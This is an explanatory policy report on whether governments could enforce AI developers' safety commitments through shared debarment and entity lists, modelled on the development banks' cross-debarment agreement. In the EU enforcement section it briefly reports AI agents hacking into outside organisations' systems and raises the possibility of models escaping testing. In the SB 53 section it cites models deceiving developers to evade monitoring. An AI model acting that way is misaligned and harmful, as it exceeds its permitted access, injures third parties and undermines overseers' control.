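# Coordinated cross-border debarment as a way to enforce AI safety commitments

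## What are debarment and AI safety commitments?

Debarment makes a firm or person ineligible for a public body's contracts or financing for a stated period. Public buyers and lenders mostly use it against suppliers that have committed fraud or paid bribes. Under cross-debarment, one institution enforces another's debarment decision without re-examining the facts. The World Bank and four regional development banks have enforced one another's debarments in this way since 2010. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes their agreement as a way to stop firms from evading sanctions. An entity list names parties to which specified exports need a licence. The best-known example is the US Commerce Department's Entity List.

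Governments could use the same tools on artificial intelligence developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of these companies have made safety commitments, which are promises about testing, safeguards, reporting or limits for their most capable models. Some of these promises are now legal duties. Outside the European Union, breaking one has little or no legal consequence. A shared exclusion scheme would make the consequences more serious. If one member government found a developer in serious breach, all the members would stop doing business with it.

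### What exclusion can take away

Exclusion is the broader term, covering any official measure that shuts a firm out of a market, contract or supply. An AI developer can lose public contracts if a ministry or army stops buying its model, and the ministry or army may tell its contractors to stop as well. The US government tried roughly this with Anthropic in 2026, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. A government can also restrict a developer's supplies. Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, often in rented data centres, and a government with authority over the chipmakers or cloud companies can forbid them to serve a particular customer. A government can also close its market, so that nobody in the territory, public or private, may buy the model.

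Governments need different powers to use these measures. A public buyer can usually act under existing procurement rules, but it controls only its own spending. Withholding chips is a much harsher penalty, and only the few countries that make the chips or the machines used to produce them can impose it. Closing a market requires a statute, and some of the harm falls on the country's own firms, which lose a tool they may depend on.

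An invented case shows why one government acting alone may achieve little. A developer called Larch sells its model to ten governments and makes $30 million a year in profit from each. Larch has promised outside testing before every release, but it skips the tests on one model, which lets it launch three months early and gain $120 million. One government finds out and debars Larch for a year. Larch loses $30 million, keeps its other nine customers and is still $90 million ahead. Its loss may be even smaller, because computing capacity is scarce and Larch can sell the capacity that government was using to someone else. At least five of the ten governments would have to debar Larch before the breach cost more than it earned. If Larch thought it had a 50% chance of not being caught, the number would rise to nine.

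### The commitments and what a breach costs

The broadest set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. The UK government added more names to its official page (2024) in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which each company agrees to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it will stay within them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this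 out before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty.

The European Union has gone furthest in attaching consequences to safety commitments. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary too, but it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which binds providers whether or not they sign the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission's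 enforcement body (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, test a model and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change these powers. Article 93, in the European Commission's current text, also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall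 it. The Commission can therefore seek to exclude a model from a market of 27 countries without first fining the provider.

So far the Commission has used its milder powers. It sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked an outside organisation, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, treats this as the first public mention of recall in connection with actual incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab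 incidents* (2026). It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A lack of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

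In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, although the developer still writes the framework and may change it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company of this size.

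New York's RAISE Act is similar to the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature then amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bipartisan draft bill released by two members of Congress in June 2026 would override state frontier safety laws such as these for three years, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

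At the federal level, developers let the government test their models under voluntary agreements, and a developer that withdrew would break no law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, examines models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. An executive order of June 2026 provided for a second voluntary arrangement, in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

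Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, doubts that any of this will stay voluntary. An agency can make participation a condition of bidding for a contract or give participants a better technical rating. Either way, a developer that stays out loses federal business, and contractors that build on its model may also require it to participate. The effect resembles debarment, except that nobody has to find that the developer did anything wrong.

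| Commitment | Who it covers | Legal force | Maximum penalty, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies in May 2024, more since | Voluntary | None |
| EU code of practice, backed by the AI Act | Code: companies that sign. Act: all providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Code voluntary; Act binding, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
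| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Binding since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Binding from 1 January 2027 | None yet; then $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| CAISI testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Voluntary | None |

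### Have companies kept their commitments?

The most direct test of the question is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company has disclosed nothing, though it may still protect its weights well. Nondisclosure seems a fair reason for a low score, but it would be a weak case for barring a company from public contracts.

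At least one breach of the Seoul commitments is clear without a rubric. Mistral and Z.ai both promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but neither had done so when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Neither has faced a legal penalty, because the commitments provide for none.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. These grades measure safety practice in general, so a low one does not show that a company broke a promise; DeepSeek, for instance, never signed at Seoul. More relevant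 here, the reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to halt on their own if a model neared a danger threshold. Some now make the decision depend on what competitors do, though the Seoul text makes no such exception.

Other breaches are much harder to establish because many of the promises are too vague to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and the commitments were often so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that no standardised external audit exists.

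Companies also revise their commitments. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace, but the next version refers only to "historical rates". Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and on a more generous reading they missed 30% altogether. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases alone, but a recount by two other models did not change the direction of the results.

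The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. Weakening a framework is therefore not a breach in itself, but doing so without explanation probably is. On that reading, xAI has the worst record, since Zhu found no published account of any of its four revisions. A government that wanted to penalise broken commitments would have to specify which version of a framework counts, or a developer could escape a penalty by editing the document first.

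Some of the newest promises have no binding text. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that rivals in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that none of them has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

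## How do development banks enforce each other's debarments?

Development banks finance roads, power lines, hospitals and other public projects, but the borrowing government usually chooses the contractors. A bank therefore punishes a dishonest contractor mainly by refusing to pay for any contract that goes to that firm. The World Bank set up a formal process for this in 1998. For the next twelve years its debarments covered only its own projects, and a firm debarred for bribery could still bid for work financed by the Asian Development Bank. Among the large development banks, only the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had a procedure for enforcing the others' decisions.

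### From common definitions to automatic enforcement

In February 2006 the heads of six development banks and the International Monetary Fund set up a joint task force on corruption. By September they had signed a Uniform Framework with common definitions of four offences and common rules for investigations. The World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions* includes the framework's text as an annex. The seven institutions' only promise on mutual enforcement was to "explore further" how one of them could support another's decisions. In the meantime, the task force recommended that each institution require bidders to disclose any sanction imposed by another.

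Talks on a stronger arrangement began in early 2009 without the International Monetary Fund, which has no mandate to investigate fraud. The World Bank's *Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions Among Multilateral Development Banks* (2010), in which the Bank's management asked its board to approve the resulting agreement, describes two options that the banks rejected. One was a joint sanctions board, a single tribunal for all of them. *Cross Debarment* (Fromageau, 2016) reports that the World Bank itself had proposed it. A joint board would have required each bank to give up control of its rules and of decisions about its own projects, and the banks worried that a joint process might weaken their immunity from lawsuits.

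The banks chose automatic enforcement, subject to a short list of conditions and a right to opt out. Another option was for each bank to keep its own system but examine every case afresh before enforcing another bank's debarment, which would have been slow and expensive. Worse, two banks might have reached different results on the same facts, and a firm could then have sued the harsher one.

The World Bank, the EBRD, and the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks signed the Cross-Debarment Agreement in Luxembourg on 9 April 2010. Robert Zoellick, then president of the World Bank, said, "Steal and cheat from one, get punished by all," in a statement published by IFC (2010), the World Bank's private-sector arm. The Asian bank and the EBRD put the agreement into effect in June 2010, the World Bank in July 2010, the Inter-American bank in May 2011 and the African bank in July 2012.

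The World Bank had always justified debarment by its duty to see that borrowers spend its loans properly. A bribe paid on another bank's project does not involve those loans, so the Bank needed another legal justification for enforcing other banks' debarments. Management argued that a firm that has cheated one bank is a risk to the others, and that excluding it is a choice of business partner, not a punishment. The Bank also had to rewrite its procurement rules and loan conditions, and ask borrowers to amend agreements already in force. According to the Bank's public list of debarred firms, these amendments never took effect for some projects in six countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Serbia. All of those projects fall under rules from before May 2010, so few of them can still be running.

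### What a bank must have in place

Because the members rely on one another's findings, each declares that its sanctions system meets these standards:

- The bank has adopted the four common definitions of sanctionable practices.
- Its investigators follow the 2006 principles. They work independently of the staff who run projects, look at evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and give the accused a chance to explain.
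- One authority investigates and a separate one decides.
- Written, public procedures guarantee the accused notice of the allegations and an opportunity to respond.
- The decision-maker must find misconduct "more probable than not", a much lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt.
- The bank has a range of sanctions and fits them to the seriousness of the case, counting aggravating and mitigating factors.

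These requirements are modest. They do not include an oral hearing, an appeal or court review, although some members go further. The agreement also does not provide for anyone to inspect a member's system, so each bank attests to its own compliance. Entry is stricter, because a new bank must sign a letter confirming that it meets all the requirements, and every existing member must consent. In 2010 the World Bank's management thought that no other bank qualified. The Islamic Development Bank later said it wanted to join and took steps towards meeting the standard, but the five founders are still the only members, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Dataset of Sanctioned firms and individuals*.

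### From the decision to the release

A case begins inside one bank, under that bank's own procedures. The World Bank expected that if several banks were investigating the same firm, they would agree on which had the strongest case and let that bank proceed. A bank that decides to debar promptly sends the other four a written notice naming the firm or person, the offence and the terms of the debarment.

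Each receiving bank checks the notice against the agreement's conditions, without reopening the facts. Under the procedure the World Bank planned in 2010, its integrity office does this check and sends the result to procurement and legal staff. If nobody objects, the firm goes on the public list of ineligible firms. If the offices cannot agree, senior management decides. Once all five banks are enforcing the debarment, the firm cannot win new contracts financed by any of them. Any member may still bring its own case against the firm for separate misconduct, and any resulting debarment can run alongside the first or follow it.

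The bank that made the original decision also decides when to release the firm. The World Bank's usual sanction is debarment with conditional release, in which the stated term is only a minimum. The firm stays debarred until the World Bank is satisfied that the firm has met set conditions, usually a working compliance programme, and the other banks keep it out for just as long. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) mentions a state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific that won its release in June 2025 after more than a decade. Thirty-nine percent of all the parties that the World Bank's Sanctions Board has sanctioned have regained their eligibility.

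### The conditions and the reasons for them

The original debarment must be based at least partly on one of the four shared offences. Corruption is giving or taking anything of value to influence someone improperly. Fraud is knowingly or recklessly misleading someone to gain a benefit or escape an obligation. Coercion is harming people or their property, or threatening to, in order to influence them. Collusion is an arrangement between two or more parties for an improper purpose, such as rigging a tender. Because the banks all use these definitions, none has to check whether conduct penalised by another bank would have been an offence under its own rules.

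However, the list of offences omits obstruction, such as destroying evidence, because the World Bank was the only member that penalised it in 2010. The Inter-American Development Bank now penalises it too, according to its *Sanctioned firms and individuals*, and obstruction featured in a third of the cases and settlements before the World Bank's first-level adjudicators in fiscal 2025, the year to June 2025. Other members still have no duty to enforce a debarment for obstruction alone. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* shows three such debarments that year, including one of two years and eight months for Grand Motors, a company in Azerbaijan. Governments drawing up a list of AI safety offences would also have to decide whether to include obstruction, and they might find it easier to prove that a developer had withheld records than that its model was unsafe.

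The first bank must also publish its decision. Publication adds to the deterrent and informs the government agencies that hire contractors, which mostly learn of debarments from public lists. But as of 2016, according to Fromageau, the Asian Development Bank did not publish most of its debarments. It named mainly repeat offenders and parties that had avoided being served with notice. Under this condition, everyone else on its private list could go on working for the other four banks.

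The banks enforce each other's debarments only if they last more than one year. Exclusion by five banks can put a firm that depends on development projects out of business, which the banks thought too harsh for lesser misconduct and likely to provoke lawsuits. They also hoped that firms would cooperate with investigators to earn a shorter term that only one bank would enforce. The exemption now seems to spare hardly anyone debarred by the World Bank. The shortest term among the 28 firms and people it debarred in fiscal 2025 was 15 months.

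Two conditions concern time. The bank must have made its decision after the agreement took effect for it, because firms already penalised under the old rules could not have expected the heavier consequences. It must also have decided within ten years of the misconduct, which matches the World Bank's own time limit.

The bank that debars a firm must have reached its finding independently. It can use a national court's judgment as evidence, but the other members need not enforce a debarment made merely because a court or another international body has acted. This rule fits the scheme because the members have vouched only for one another's procedures. Without it, if one bank adopted an unreliable judgment, the other four might have to enforce it too.

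Only the bank that set a debarment's term can change it, so the dates stay the same at all five banks. A firm that wants to return has to convince just one bank.

### The opt-out

A bank may decline to enforce a debarment that meets every condition if enforcement would conflict with its "legal or other institutional considerations". It must notify the other members in writing but does not have to give a reason, and the other members continue to enforce the debarment.

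The World Bank needed to be able to opt out without giving reasons because of its Voluntary Disclosure Program, in which firms confess past misconduct on Bank projects. In return, the Bank keeps their names secret and does not debar them for what they confess. If another member debarred a participant, the Bank might have to opt out, and explaining why would expose the firm. It would face a similar conflict if it had already settled with a firm over the same conduct. Management also wanted protection against a debarment so broad that it would damage another bank's work, and Fromageau adds that a bank might need a debarred firm's help in an emergency.

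Management conceded that opt-outs would endanger the whole system unless they were exceptional. It expected the duty to notify to discourage banks from opting out, and it planned to ask firms about other investigations before admitting them to the disclosure programme. Having no opt-out seemed worse, because a bank with a real legal obstacle would then have had to leave the agreement.

By early 2016 no member had used the opt-out clause. Banks had declined to enforce a very small number of debarment notices, but because a condition was not met. This is a good record that includes some large firms. It is weaker evidence of how governments would act, because they would have far more reason to protect a national AI company than a development bank has to protect a contractor. An opt-out that required no reasons would let them do so without having to defend the decision.

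### The Telconet case

On 19 December 2024 the Inter-American Development Bank put Telconet, an Ecuadorian telecommunications company, on its list of sanctioned firms, along with several related companies and two people, as Primicias' *El BID sanciona a los Topic y sus empresas por "prácticas corruptas"* reported. The bank's summary, *SNC63* (2024), leaves out the firm's name, but the country, year, offence and term match Telconet's case.

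According to that summary, the bank's investigators accused the firm of helping to launder bribes that a third party had paid to a high-ranking official, and of making improper contributions to the official's political campaign. The alleged purpose was to secure regulatory approvals for a project that the bank's private-sector arm was financing. A sanctions officer found the charges more likely than not to be true and imposed an eight-year sanction. The firm appealed, and the bank's Sanctions Committee raised the term to eleven years. The committee cited interference with the investigation and the role of the firm's management, among other factors, and found nothing mitigating. It also extended the sanction to affiliates, including one company that a sanctioned principal controlled (Inter-American Development Bank, *SNC66*, 2024).

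The decision then went to the other members. It met several of the agreement's conditions for enforcement: the offence was corruption, the bank had published the sanction, and eleven years is well over the minimum. The Inter-American bank had also been applying the agreement since 2011, and its own staff had investigated the case. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the decision came within ten years of the misconduct, because the summary gives no dates. Telconet says the case concerns a loan from 2015, and the decision met the limit if the misconduct took place no earlier than December 2014. During fiscal 2025, the World Bank enforced the debarment for the full eleven years against Telconet and six linked parties, including companies in the United States and the Bahamas.

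Telconet denied any corruption and said it had appealed. Primicias noted that the companies and the family behind them had never been prosecuted for corruption in Ecuador, and that in October 2023 a judge there had closed a money-laundering investigation of one of the two men. The World Bank's role was only to decide whether the notice met the conditions, not to weigh these facts. The system is meant to work this way, but its main risk is that other banks would adopt an error by the first bank without examining it.

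The exclusion may be much shorter than eleven years. From 1 January 2029 the Inter-American bank can end it if the firm shows that it has an effective compliance programme, has had the programme independently assessed and has fixed the gaps. The World Bank would then have to lift its debarment too.

### How many debarments the banks enforce

Fromageau collected figures on how many debarments each member enforced for the others in the first six years. A debarment that four banks enforce counts four times.

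| Enforcing bank | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | – | – | 38 | 284 | 98 | 61 |
| Asian Development Bank | 8 | 49 | 108 | 324 | 99 | 99 |
| EBRD | 26 | 59 | 77 | 328 | 87 | 66 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | – | 36 | 40 | 205 | 65 | 31 |
| World Bank | 0 | 16 | 54 | 26 | 15 | 27 |
| Total | 34 | 160 | 317 | 1,167 | 364 | 284 |

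The peak in 2013 came from a single case. That April, the World Bank debarred the Canadian construction firm SNC-Lavalin and its affiliates, 197 entities in all, for ten years over misconduct connected with projects in Bangladesh and Cambodia. The four other banks each enforced all 197 debarments, which made 788 enforcements, about two-thirds of the year's total. The World Bank made only 138 of the 2,326 enforcements in the table, presumably because it had issued most of the debarments itself.

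Since then, the numbers of debarments the World Bank sends and receives have become closer. In fiscal 2025 it enforced 20 debarments from other members and notified them of 26 of its own. Sixteen of the 20 came from the Inter-American bank, three from the EBRD, one from the Asian bank and none from the African bank. The 20 came from fewer than 20 cases, because seven were of Telconet and its linked parties and three more appear to come from a single German case. The World Bank received 4,268 complaints that year and opened 65 external investigations, so only a small share of complaints leads to a debarment notice to the other banks.

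These are the latest figures as of August 2026, when the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* page listed no report for fiscal 2026. The Bank released its fiscal 2025 report in December 2025, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

### Banks outside the agreement

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), launched in 2015 and based in Beijing, enforces the members' debarments without being a member. It voluntarily adopted their list from 1 March 2017, which shut out close to a thousand firms and people at once (AIIB, 2017). Its head of compliance, Hamid Sharif, said at the time that the bank hoped to join eventually (Ravelo, 2017, *AIIB voluntarily adopts MDBs’ cross-debarment list*). It has not joined, and its list still combines its own cases with those of the five members. Other banks have also adopted the members' list without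 joining, according to the New Development Bank's *Key Findings MDBs Procurement Policy Frameworks* (2025).

The AIIB needs nobody's consent to copy the list in this way, and doing so takes little work because the five members do the investigating. The members, however, have no duty to notify the AIIB of their decisions or to enforce the debarments it imposes. A small country that can't test frontier models could join in excluding an AI developer on the same terms, if it accepted having no say in the decision.

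The European Investment Bank (EIB), the lending arm of the European Union, took part in the 2006 framework and hosted the signing of the 2010 agreement, but did not sign it. It was still developing its sanctions system, and EU courts and other EU bodies could review its debarments. If it had debarred a firm because the World Bank had done so, the firm might have challenged the debarment before an EU court. The court could then have examined the World Bank's decision, even though the agreement's members had agreed not to reopen each other's decisions. The EIB's president, Philippe Maystadt, promised to look for a way to join within EU law and to take the other banks' decisions fully into account in the meantime.

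The European Investment Bank has since built the exclusion system it lacked. Its *Exclusion Policy* (2018) provides for a three-stage review and negotiated settlements, and lets the bank weigh the same mitigating and aggravating circumstances as its peers. The bank also publishes its own list of excluded firms. In April 2026, the European Investment Bank, the EBRD and the Council of Europe Development Bank agreed to rely on one another's procurement rules in projects they finance together outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe’s development banks simplify rules to speed up cross-border projects*. However, the European Investment Bank remains outside the Cross-Debarment Agreement and, as an EU institution, is subject to the EU's courts.

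The five development banks that enforce each other's debarments are generally immune from lawsuits, and by 2010 none had lost a defamation claim over a debarment. By contrast, *Cross-Debarment* (Yukins, 2013) explains that a firm debarred by a US agency can ask a federal court to overturn the decision as arbitrary or unlawful, although the courts defer heavily to the agency. The paper also found that governments were generally not bound by the debarments of other governments or of international institutions. Automatic enforcement is much easier within a single legal system. When one US federal agency debars a contractor, all the others must stop awarding it contracts.

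## How do entity lists work across allied countries?

Governments have a stronger reason to coordinate on export controls than on procurement bans, because a machine that one country withholds is often for sale in another. The US Entity List has the broadest reach. Some US allies keep their own entity lists and others don't, but none is legally required to copy another country's entries.

### How a company gets onto the US list

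The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Entity List but does not decide alone who goes on it. That is up to the End-User Review Committee, which brings together the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. Any department on the committee can propose a listing to the chair, who comes from Commerce.
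2. The committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal, unless all its members agree to wait.
3. A majority is enough to add the company.
4. A department that disagrees can take the matter to two more senior bodies and finally to the President.
5. BIS publishes the listing as an amendment to the export regulations.

The company has no part in this process, but once listed, it can ask to be removed. BIS (2008) wrote this right into the regulations when it widened the grounds for listing. The same committee decides the request, but this time the vote must be unanimous, so one department can keep a company on the list unless another takes the dispute higher. If the committee refuses, the company cannot appeal further within the Commerce Department. According to BIS, the committee also reviews the whole list once a year.

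BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the standard for a listing. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a lower bar than that of the development banks, which have to find that a firm probably committed an offence. The committee can also act on what a company might do in future.

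The regulation gives examples of conduct that justifies a listing, such as supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing US officials' checks on how a buyer is using a product. Since these are only examples, the committee could probably list a foreign AI developer for ignoring a safety commitment if it saw the breach as a threat to American security. It can also list a company that has done nothing wrong if the company's government has persistently blocked inspections. A developer might then lose its suppliers because of its own government's decision, which would be hard to defend as a penalty for breaking a promise.

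The committee cannot list American companies, however, because the regulation excludes any "U.S. person". Washington could use the list against DeepSeek or Mistral but not against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so most of the leading frontier developers are exempt. An ally could in principle restrict its own exports to them, but without a matching US listing.

### What a listing forbids

A suppler needs a licence from BIS before sending a listed company the items named in its entry, which can include everything under US export rules. The requirement applies whether the company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. It also applies to American goods abroad, so a German distributor needs a licence to resell a US-made instrument to a listed firm. Most of the usual licensing exemptions do not apply. A listing does not freeze a company's assets or ban all trade with it.

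BIS also specifies in each entry how it will judge licence applications. A presumption of denial means it will almost always refuse, while case-by-case review gives the supplier a real chance. BIS can apply both policies to the same company. When it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, it set a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and promised case-by-case review for the rest. For Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, BIS reviews some foreign-made items case by case if they can support only networks older than 5G. A government that wanted to put pressure on an AI developer without destroying it could draw similar distinctions, for example by refusing chips for training new models but allowing spare parts for existing data centres.

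BIS can also act faster and less publicly by writing to a single exporter to require a licence for a particular customer, without naming that customer on the list. An official can give this notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS says it can also list an address that several suspect companies share, which applies the licence requirement to everyone trading from there. Subsidiaries are harder to cover. A September 2025 rule extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but within weeks the US suspended it for a year, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

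### Goods made abroad with US technology

A listed company could easily avoid an ordinary licence requirement if it could buy the same product from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. The foreign direct product rule is meant to prevent this by applying US export law to some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States, even if those goods contain no American parts.

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule, for different groups of companies. The version for Huawei has two tests, and a product needs a US licence only if it meets both:

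- **The product.** It comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment does.
- **The customer.** The seller knows that Huawei is a party to the sale, or that the product will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses Japanese silicon to make a chip that Huawei designed, and the chip will go into a phone assembled in China. The chip still needs a US licence if the factory tests it on a machine built with American technology, because the rule counts testing equipment as essential. Even an unfinished wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, would need one.

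Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers most of the world's supply. The US first applied it to Huawei in May 2020 and widened it that August, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped shipping to Huawei in September, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). Taiwan added Huawei to its own list almost five years later.

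### What allied lists do

Japan has published an End User List since 2002 to inform exporters about foreign organisations that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Since October 2025 it has also covered conventional weapons. The list then grew by 87 names to 835, according to METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025), which describes it as "not an embargo list". An exporter needs a licence to supply a listed organisation unless the goods clearly will not be used for weapons.

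In practice, Japan's list leaves much of the judgment to the exporter. METI (2025) explains that a firm must look at the intended use and the terms of the deal, and that a customer's absence from the list does not make a sale safe. The ministry chooses the names from its own analysis of "various information" and publishes no standard of proof. Removing a name means only that the ministry's concern has eased to some extent, and exporters must still check what the customer plans to do with the goods. The system does not require Japan to list a company because the United States has listed it.

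Taiwan's list is stricter and about 13 times as long. On 10 June 2025 the government added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, bringing the total to 10,844 (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). Taiwanese companies now need official approval before they ship anything to either company (Fortune, 2025). The government added another 145 names in June 2026 (Global Trade Alert, *Chinese Taipei*, 2026).

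Taiwan's trade administration said it took the 2025 additions to its entity list mainly from the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Taiwan copies these lists voluntarily, as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank does with the development banks' list. It decides what to copy and when, and it doesn't have to remove a company when the country that first listed it does.

The European Union's nearest equivalent is Annex IV of Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions on Russia. The annex names several hundred Russian military end-users and their suppliers, including companies in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody in the EU may sell them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, or other technology that could strengthen Russia's armed forces. National authorities can allow exceptions only in narrow cases, such as an emergency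 that threatens public health.

EU governments add names to the annex by unanimous decision, and each name then binds all 27 countries. This is the nearest thing to cross-debarment in export controls, because a Dutch exporter must obey a listing that Estonia may have proposed. But it depends on a common body of law that every member must apply, which other allies lack. A single government can also veto a new name, and the wider sanctions lapse unless all members agree to renew them every six months. The EU has no general list of this kind for companies unconnected with Russia's war or another sanctions programme.

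Britain does not publish a general entity list either. Its government can tell an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence because the goods may end up in weapons or with certain foreign militaries. It can also take the much heavier step of putting a company on its sanctions list, which normally freezes the company's assets and stops people in Britain from supplying it with money or goods. Britain makes these decisions under its own laws and need not follow an American listing. It restricted Huawei's sales rather than its supplies, ordering telecoms operators in 2022 to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

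### How governments bring their controls into line

Allies have no duty to recognise one another's listings, and they have found it easiest to agree on which goods to control. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use items, but each state decides for itself who may buy them. Taiwan is not a member but takes account of Wassenaar and similar agreements when it revises its own lists (Taipei Times, 2025). It also rewards countries that take part by allowing longer export permits. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit normally lasts six months but can last two years if the destination belongs to all four of the main control regimes.

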